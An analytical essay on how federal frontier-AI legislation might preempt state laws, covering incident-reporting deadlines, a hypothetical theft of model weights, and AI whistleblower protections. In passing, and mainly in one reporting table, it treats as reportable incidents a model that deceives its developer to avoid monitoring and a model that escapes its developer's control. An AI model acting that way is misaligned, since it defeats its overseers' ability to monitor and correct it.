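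The best objection to a federal floor is that it lets one state make policy for the whole country. If California required a particular safety test before release, people in Texas would probably get the same tested model, but later and perhaps at a higher price, and they couldn't vote out the Californian legislators responsible. States could raise the standard but not lower it, so the minimum Congress negotiated would soon matter only to developers that avoided the strictest state.

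Supporters of a ceiling more often complain of a patchwork. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the July bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The two complaints conflict, because if every developer follows the strictest state, each has one set of rules in practice, whatever the other 49 states require. The patchwork complaint is right only where no single product or document can satisfy every state, for example if one state required a model to refuse all questions about dangerous viruses and another required it to answer such questions from public health researchers.

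Defenders of a floor can reply that the strictest state's influence depends on what it regulates. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Stricter rules of that kind place little burden on developers and none on people in Texas. Maloy's support also suggests that the freedom to add safeguards appeals to some legislators outside the states with the strictest laws.

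That reply doesn't cover the measures California is now considering. An order to shut down a model, or to stop using AI to design its successor, would affect every customer in the country. Defenders of a floor could point out that the dormant Commerce Clause would still apply, and that Congress could later preempt a state rule that went too far. But neither check is quick, because a challenger would probably need to show a clearly excessive burden under *Ross*, and Congress has found it hard to pass any AI law.

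The objection therefore justifies treating the two kinds of rule differently. Congress could set a floor for disclosure and incident reporting, where a stricter state imposes little on anyone else. It could also make the federal emergency power exclusive, so that no single state could withdraw a model from national use. Developers would still face some duplication. States would lose the strongest power they are considering and would have to trust a federal official to act in an emergency.

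### How to decide which law is stronger

Both House proposals depend on comparing the strength of state and federal rules. A state deadline of 72 hours is stronger than a federal one of 15 days if the rules are otherwise the same, but in AI law they rarely are. New York's deadline is shorter than the one in the June draft, but its definition of an incident is narrower. If Congress enacted the June definition and deadline as a floor, the two rules would treat four events as follows.

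| Event | New York's rule | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Within 15 days |
| A developer loses control of a model and nobody is hurt | No report | Within 15 days |
| A developer loses control of a model and someone dies | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, if it counts as loss of control or a failed safeguard |

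One approach is to compare the state and federal laws provision by provision, as HIPAA does for medical privacy. New York's deadline is stronger than the federal one, but its definition is weaker. If a judge kept the deadline and struck the definition, the deadline would have nothing to apply to. If the judge instead applied the deadline to the federal definition, developers would have to report all four events within 72 hours, a duty that neither legislature enacted.

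The difficulty comes from splitting the rule too finely. A deadline and a definition only make sense together, so a court should treat them as one duty and consider each kind of event separately. New York's rule would then survive for the death and probably for the deception. Federal law alone would govern the two events without injuries. State officials would learn of the death by day 3 and federal officials of all the events by day 15, and the developer would send two reports about the death.

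The alternative is to judge each law as a whole, much as the Clean Air Act does when it compares California's car standards "in the aggregate". Suppose that over a year a developer has ten thefts or escapes that hurt nobody and one that kills someone. New York would receive one report, and the federal government would receive eleven, though more slowly. If the purpose is to learn from near misses, the federal rule is clearly stronger. If the purpose is to respond to disasters, New York's 72-hour deadline matters mainly once the danger has passed, because the state's separate 24-hour rule already covers emergencies. The broader federal definition is probably worth more than getting reports 12 days sooner, since an event outside the definition need not be reported at all.

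But if a court accepted that conclusion, it would strike New York's rule, and the only effect would be that New York learned of the death up to 12 days later, since the federal duty applies either way. An aggregate test makes sense for cars because California's package of standards replaces the federal package. Under a floor, state law only adds to federal law. Congress could reasonably tell courts to keep the state rule in doubtful cases, because wrongly keeping it leaves developers with an unnecessary report, while wrongly striking it takes away information that officials may need.

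Reversing the example shows why the unit of comparison matters. Suppose federal law has the 72-hour deadline and the narrow definition, and a state has the 15-day deadline and the broad one. A judge who compared only the deadlines would strike down the state's as weaker, leaving developers with no deadline for reporting harmless thefts. A judge who compared the laws event by event would keep the state's deadline for those thefts, because federal law does not require developers to report them. The state's deadline would be preempted only for events that developers must already report to the federal government within 72 hours.

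Congress could write this into a short test, under which a state duty is stronger if a developer that did only what federal law requires would violate it. The test would cover state laws with faster deadlines, wider definitions or extra recipients. It would also protect a state rule that required the same facts on a different form, so Congress would have to add that the difference must give officials or the public earlier, fuller or more reliable information. The test would also need a security exception, because a state law that made a developer publish details of an unfixed flaw would give the public fuller information but also help attackers.

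The test is harder to apply to audits. One audit a year by a demanding auditor may reveal more than two by a lenient one, and neither statute's text will show which kind the developer hired. Congress could let a state keep its audit requirement unless the federal audit covers the same questions, gives the auditor at least the same access, and happens at least as often. States would keep some redundant audits under that rule, and each would cost developers much more than a redundant report.

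### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Thune will no longer be majority leader, Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, and Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, will be in the majority party. The sponsors can reintroduce either House proposal once the new Congress meets. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

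A floor would still have to meet the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Trump could then veto it, because a bill that let California go further would not give him the single light standard he has asked for. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans. Supporters of a floor might attach it to a spending or defense bill that the president needed, but supporters of preemption tried a similar approach in 2025 and failed.

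States are in a stronger bargaining position than they were in the fight over credit reports, when the preemption clause was already law and consumer groups wanted something from Congress. Developers and the White House now need a new statute to get a ceiling, and legislators who want to protect state laws can refuse to pass one. By refusing, however, they would also give up the chance to create a federal power to stop a dangerous model anywhere in the country, which only Congress can do.

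A trade is therefore more likely than a pure floor while Trump is president. Developers would get uniform rules on a few subjects, and in return Congress would impose federal duties strong enough to persuade Democrats to give up the state versions. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock wrote that a bill like the June draft with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Peters's support for the July bill shows some Democrats would accept a ceiling on those terms. Trahan's move toward a floor suggests others now expect to get more.

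Delay also means that more state laws will be in effect before Congress acts. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins. A ceiling passed later that year would end reporting duties that developers were already meeting in three states, and its sponsors would have to explain why the federal replacements were better.

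## Which state duties would survive under each design

If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, it could combine the same federal duties with very different rules about state law. A federal 72-hour incident report could sit alongside California's report, replace it, or set a minimum for it. Five designs cover most of the possibilities:

- **Conflict preemption only:** Congress enacts the duties in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act and adds no clause on state law.
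- **Occupied field:** Congress enacts the same duties, and a court finds that it left states no room to regulate catastrophic risk from frontier models.
- **Ban on development rules:** Congress enacts the June draft, which bars state laws "specifically regulating" model development.
- **Ban by subject area:** Congress enacts the July bill with its ban on state rules about transparency, audits and incident reports, and courts apply the ban to every state duty on those subjects, old or new.
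- **Floor:** Congress enacts the July duties, keeps stronger state rules and displaces weaker ones, as Trahan proposed in November.

The table gives the more likely outcome for each state duty. Only Illinois requires an audit, only New York and Illinois require a filing, and only California and Illinois have the last two duties listed in their AI laws. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, so a state rule as strong as the federal one counts as surviving.

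| State duty | Conflict preemption only | Occupied field | Ban on development rules | Ban by subject area | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Survives | Falls | Falls | Falls | Survives |
| Transparency report | Survives | Falls | Uncertain | Falls | Survives |
| Incident report | Survives | Falls | Uncertain | Falls | Uncertain |
| Internal-use report | Survives | Falls | Uncertain | Falls | Uncertain |
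| Audit | Survives | Falls | Falls | Falls | Survives |
| Agency filing | Survives | Falls | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Ban on retaliation | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Internal reporting channel | Survives | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Survives |

### The contested cells

If only conflict preemption applied, developers' strongest argument would be against state incident reports. The July bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce to restrict incident reports to staff with "a specific need to know". A developer could argue that separate copies in three state governments would defeat the purpose of that restriction. But the bill also lets any state attorney general opt in to receive the reports, so Congress would plainly have accepted that state officials would see them.

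The states could also remove most of the duplication themselves. All three laws let officials accept a federal standard in place of a state one. The July bill's incident rules are at least as strict as any state's, and its annual compliance audit might satisfy Illinois's extra condition. If all three states accepted the federal rules, a developer could file one federal report and send New York a copy.

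A court is unlikely to find that Congress had occupied the whole field, because the June and July texts both list state laws that survive and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. The greater risk to state laws is a narrower finding like the one in *Locke*, where an instruction to the Coast Guard to collect casualty reports was enough to displace Washington State's reporting requirement. A court that followed *Locke* could strike down state incident reporting and leave the other duties in force, even if the federal statute had no preemption clause.

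The ban on development rules creates the most uncertainty, because the state laws weren't written to separate development from deployment. Frameworks and audits mostly concern decisions before release, so those duties would probably be preempted. A transparency report is due at release, so the draft's exception for activities "upon or after" deployment would probably preserve the report's basic contents, such as intended uses and supported languages. But a large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework. If the state could no longer require a framework, the developer could say it had no such assessments to summarize.

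New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy or operate" a frontier model without a current filing. Under the June draft, only the word "develop" is vulnerable to preemption, so a court could strike it and still require the filing from any large developer with a model in use. Under the July bill, the outcome depends on whether the filing, which lists addresses and owners, relates to reducing catastrophic risk.

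The July ban on transparency rules covers disclosures about a model's characteristics only where they relate to catastrophic risk, so a state could still require a developer to publish its contact details and a new model's release date and languages. These facts make up most of the short report that smaller developers must publish now, but safety officials would learn very little from them.

Whether the internal reporting channel would survive is uncertain under three designs. It protects employees, as a ban on retaliation does, but it also requires the company to investigate each concern, update the employee every month and brief its directors every quarter. In *English*, the Supreme Court asked whether a state law had a direct and substantial effect on safety decisions. A rule on who inside the company must be told about a hazard comes closer to having that effect than a lawsuit over a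 firing does.

Under a floor, the uncertain cells depend on what makes a rule stronger. New York and Illinois have the same incident deadline as the July bill for every event they cover. California's deadline is 12 days longer, which would make its rule weaker on speed, but its report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which would have no right to the federal report. If Congress decides that an extra recipient makes a rule stronger, all three state reports survive. The same question arises for internal-use reports, because California lets a developer set its own schedule by notifying the state, while the July bill requires the Under Secretary to agree to the schedule. For filings, New York's two-year renewal is weaker than the federal annual renewal, and Illinois's is about equal to it.

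### Where the precedents part, and the words that matter most

Courts have agreed most about retaliation. In *English*, *Branche* and *Watson*, employees won the right to sue under state law despite an occupied field or a broad "related to" clause, because a suit over a dismissal doesn't regulate how a company runs a reactor or an airline. The main exception, *Ventress*, rested on detailed federal rules about pilots' medical fitness, which have no equivalent for AI engineers. The ban on retaliation therefore survives in every column. It is least secure under the June draft, since Trahan's office listed whistleblower rules among the standards that the draft would federalize. But a court would start with the draft's text, and firing someone is not an act performed on a model before deployment.

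The precedents differ on whether a state can keep a duty by copying the federal one. A state could do so in *Medtronic*, where Congress had barred requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and in *Jones v. Google*, where it had barred inconsistent liability. Copying failed in *Locke* and *Gobeille* because the Court concluded that Congress wanted one reporting system. The survival of a state 72-hour reporting duty identical to the federal one could therefore depend on a few words in the federal statute.

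The July bill bars only "new" substantive obligations, and the table assumes that this covers existing obligations too. If Congress replaced "new" with "enacted after the date of this Act", the five duties that fall under the subject-area ban would survive, as would the two uncertain ones. No other small change would alter as many cells in the table. This change would also freeze state law at its 2026 level, so California could not add the independent testing its officials recommended in November.

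If "new" instead means beyond what federal law requires, which is probably the best reading, states could keep most of their requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and audits once the matching federal duties were in force. State requirements for incident and internal-use reports would be less certain to survive, because sending the same facts to a second government is arguably an extra obligation. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a uniform national standard, and a developer would cite that aim to challenge any state duty that duplicates a federal one.

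Three other changes would each settle about three cells:

- In the June draft, Congress could provide that a report about a model already in use is not a rule on development, and could define whether internal use counts as deployment. That would decide the transparency, incident and internal-use rows.
- In any of the designs, it could write that nothing in the act limits state law on retaliation or on how employers receive safety concerns. That would save the internal channel wherever it is now uncertain.
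- In a floor, it could specify that a duty to inform a state office counts as stronger. That would save the incident and internal-use reports, and probably the filings.

A clause that preserves state law should begin with "nothing in this act", not the narrower "nothing in this section" that both sponsors used.

### Stolen weights on March 1, 2027

At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer discovers that thieves have copied the weights of a model it released in January, though nobody has been hurt.

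None of the three state laws requires a report of this theft, because each covers theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The July bill would require a report to the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on March 4. The June draft would require one to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, by March 16. Preemption would not affect reporting here, since there is no state duty to displace. State attorneys general who had opted in would learn of the theft only because of the federal law.

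Suppose the developer also learns that morning that the thieves used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. All three state laws now apply. The table shows who must receive an incident report, assuming the federal law is in force and its reporting channel is open.

| Design | Federal report | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | None | New York's financial services department, and Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general, by March 4; California's Office of Emergency Services by March 16 |
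| Conflict preemption only | Under Secretary by March 4 | All of the above |
| Occupied field | Under Secretary by March 4 | None |
| Ban on development rules | CAISI by March 16 | Probably all of the above |
| Ban by subject area | Under Secretary by March 4 | None |
| Floor | Under Secretary by March 4 | New York and Illinois by March 4; California uncertain |

If the thieves are still attacking hospitals, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on March 2. The three states and both federal texts set that 24-hour limit for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The June draft, however, requires the developer to report to CAISI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. One call to the FBI could satisfy the July bill and probably the state laws.

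Under the June draft, the duty to report the theft to the states would probably survive because the model was already on the market. If the thieves had taken an unreleased model, the developer could argue that guarding it was part of development. The states would answer that the reports concern a crime by outsiders, while the draft defines development as acts the developer performs or directs. The states' argument is reasonable but untested.

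A developer can comply with every law despite the different deadlines. Each deadline is the latest time for filing, so a developer that sends every report by 9 a.m. on March 4 meets them all, including the two that fall on March 16. Preparing several forms during an emergency would be a burden, but courts do not treat a burden as impossibility.

A true conflict would arise only if federal law barred the developer from telling the states about the theft or required it to get federal permission first, and neither bill does either. A narrower conflict could arise if the government classified some details of the theft, but the developer could leave those details out of its state reports and still file the rest on time.

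State law will almost certainly govern a theft on March 1, 2027. The July bill lapses on January 3 if Congress doesn't pass it. Even if the new Congress passed the same text on its first day, Commerce would have until early July to open its reporting channel. In that case, if courts applied the bill's ban on state rules to existing laws, neither state nor federal law would require a 72-hour report of the theft.

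### Whistleblowers: reporting a violation and reporting a danger

A ban on retaliation can survive preemption and still lose much of its value. SB 53 protects a safety employee who reports either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If federal law displaced the act's other duties, employees would have few violations left to report. The protection for reporting a danger would still work, because it doesn't depend on any other part of the act.

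Suppose a security engineer in California warned her manager in February that the model weights were poorly guarded, and the company fired her. Her job involves managing the risk of theft, so she is probably a covered employee. At present, her easiest claim is that the company wasn't following its published framework, which must describe how it protects unreleased weights. She could support this claim by comparing the framework with what she saw at work.

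If the framework duty were preempted, she would instead need reasonable cause to believe that the weak security could lead to a catastrophe, which is difficult to show before anyone has stolen or misused a model.

An employee who reported a breach of her company's framework before any court had ruled on preemption might still be protected. SB 53's test is whether she had reasonable cause to believe that a violation had occurred, and she could argue that she reasonably thought the law still applied. That argument would fail once a court had clearly held that the law was preempted.

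Bullock notes that state whistleblower laws, including California's, already protect employees who disclose violations of federal law. If Congress required developers to follow their frameworks, the engineer could also report a breach of that federal duty and sue under California's general statute. But the duty might not begin until a year after enactment under the July bill, and the 2025 moratorium had no federal duties.

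Employees in New York and Illinois depend less on their states' AI laws for whistleblower protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, observe that most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of legal violations, and name New York as an exception. Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has also protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and Illinois added similar protection to its general whistleblower statute in 2025. These statutes apply to every industry, so both federal texts would leave them in force. California, where most of the relevant employees live, would lose the most if its AI-specific protection were preempted.

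### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. A House companion followed, and its prime sponsor was Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act a year later had no whistleblower section. The law firm summary Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) lists three kinds of report that the bill would protect:

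- a security flaw that could let someone steal an AI system;
- a violation of federal law;
- an inadequate response to a "substantial and specific" danger from an AI system to public health, public safety or national security.

An employee could report to a regulator, the police, a supervisor or anyone at the company with authority to investigate. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could then sue for reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees.

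The engineer in the example would have a much better claim under this bill than under SB 53. Poorly guarded weights are a security flaw that could enable theft, so she would not have to prove a catastrophic danger or identify a broken law. The bill would also protect employees at any company that uses AI, not only safety staff at frontier developers.

Sayidali and colleagues consider the broader danger test the bill's most important feature. For decades, federal law has applied a "substantial and specific" danger test to government employees, and courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. They imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Under SB 53, the danger might have been too small, since a hack of one company is unlikely to kill 50 people or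 cost $1 billion.

The bill also covers pressure that stops short of dismissal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI relented after press coverage, but he had little legal protection. Under Grassley's bill, no contract could remove an employee's rights, and an arbitration agreement could not keep a retaliation claim out of court.

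The bill has been in committee for most of the time since it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed adding nearly the same protections to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. It is unclear whether their amendment succeeded. Sayidali and colleagues welcomed the change but thought neither version dealt with every way companies discourage employees from speaking.

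### The letter against a trade

A federal whistleblower law is popular with both parties, so legislators could offer it to Democrats in exchange for preemption. Ten organizations and seven individuals rejected such a deal in advance on December 2, 2025, during the debate over adding preemption to that year's defense bill. The signatories included the National Whistleblower Center, Kokotajlo, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Their letter to congressional leaders, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), supports Grassley's bill but says that its protections "must never be traded for preemption".

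The signatories argued that preemption would remove the state standards that define what whistleblowers can report, protection for reporting a breach of those standards, and protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. On the second point, they warned that employees would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". They added that courts in 47 states protect employees who report violations of public policy, but that this protection also weakens when a state loses the statutes that express the policy.

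Their first two points are strong against the kind of preemption proposed in 2025, which included no federal duties to replace the state ones. They are weaker against the July bill, because employees could report breaches of the new federal duties once those began. The third point goes too far, because a federal law could displace SB 53's protection for reporting a danger only if it were broad enough to cover employment rules, and even then the reasoning in *English* would help California.

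Grassley's bill would also work better without state AI laws than the letter suggests, because two of its three categories of protected disclosures don't require a violation. But protecting whistleblowers doesn't guarantee that anyone can act on their warnings. If a state had lost its power over frontier models and Congress had created no federal power to replace it, an official could receive an engineer's evidence of weak security and have no authority to make the company fix it.

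Under a floor, states would not have to give up their own protections in exchange for federal ones. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a strong floor that states could exceed. They mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Giving these protections lower priority makes sense under a floor, because those in California and Illinois would stay in force while Congress debated a federal version.

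### What remains if the state duties fall

Developers would probably keep publishing much of what the states now require. CSIS found that the state bills that became law mirrored existing industry practice. But the public would lose the ability to hold companies to those documents. Without SB 53's duty to publish and explain changes, a developer could weaken a threshold just before a release without telling anyone.

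Voluntary publication is a much poorer substitute for incident and internal-use reports, because a company attracts customers by describing its safeguards but mostly embarrasses itself by describing how they failed. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September complained that AI companies had not been "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

General consumer law would still apply to what developers choose to publish. If a company promised to place each model in a risk tier and then didn't, as the Midas Project alleges OpenAI did, a state could argue that the promise was deceptive. California's Unfair Competition Law applies to all businesses, so it would have a good chance of surviving either federal text. The state would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead its intended audience, which is easier for a sales page than for a long technical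 framework.

Deception is hard to detect from outside, so these cases often depend on employees reporting it. A bill that Trahan and two other House members introduced in October would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The FTC polices deceptive business practices, including those of AI developers. If the bill passed, an engineer who knew that a safeguard their company had described publicly did not exist could report the deception and be protected without relying on any AI statute.

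States could also put disclosure terms in their own contracts. California, for example, could buy AI services only from developers that publish a framework, accept an annual audit and report stolen weights within 72 hours. The July bill expressly protects state rules on government purchasing. The June draft doesn't, so a state would have to rely on the general principle that a government may choose its suppliers.

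That principle has limits. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law. Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish conduct unrelated to what it bought, which the Court treated as regulation. Under a statute like the June draft, California would therefore be on safer legal ground asking for reports about the model it uses than about everything the developer builds. A developer could also decline the contract, but if several states used the same terms, declining would be costly for a company that wants government business nationwide.

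Foreign law is the one source of mandatory disclosure that Congress cannot preempt. The European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights. In the example, the developer would have to tell the AI Office by March 6 even if it did not have to report to any American government.

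Under European rules, developers would keep writing frameworks and tracking incidents, and they could reuse that work in the United States with little extra work. But they send the full frameworks and incident reports to the AI Office, not to the public, and the rules may not cover a model that a company never offers in Europe. The AI Office also has no duty to pass reports to California, so the state's emergency officials could first learn of an incident from the news.
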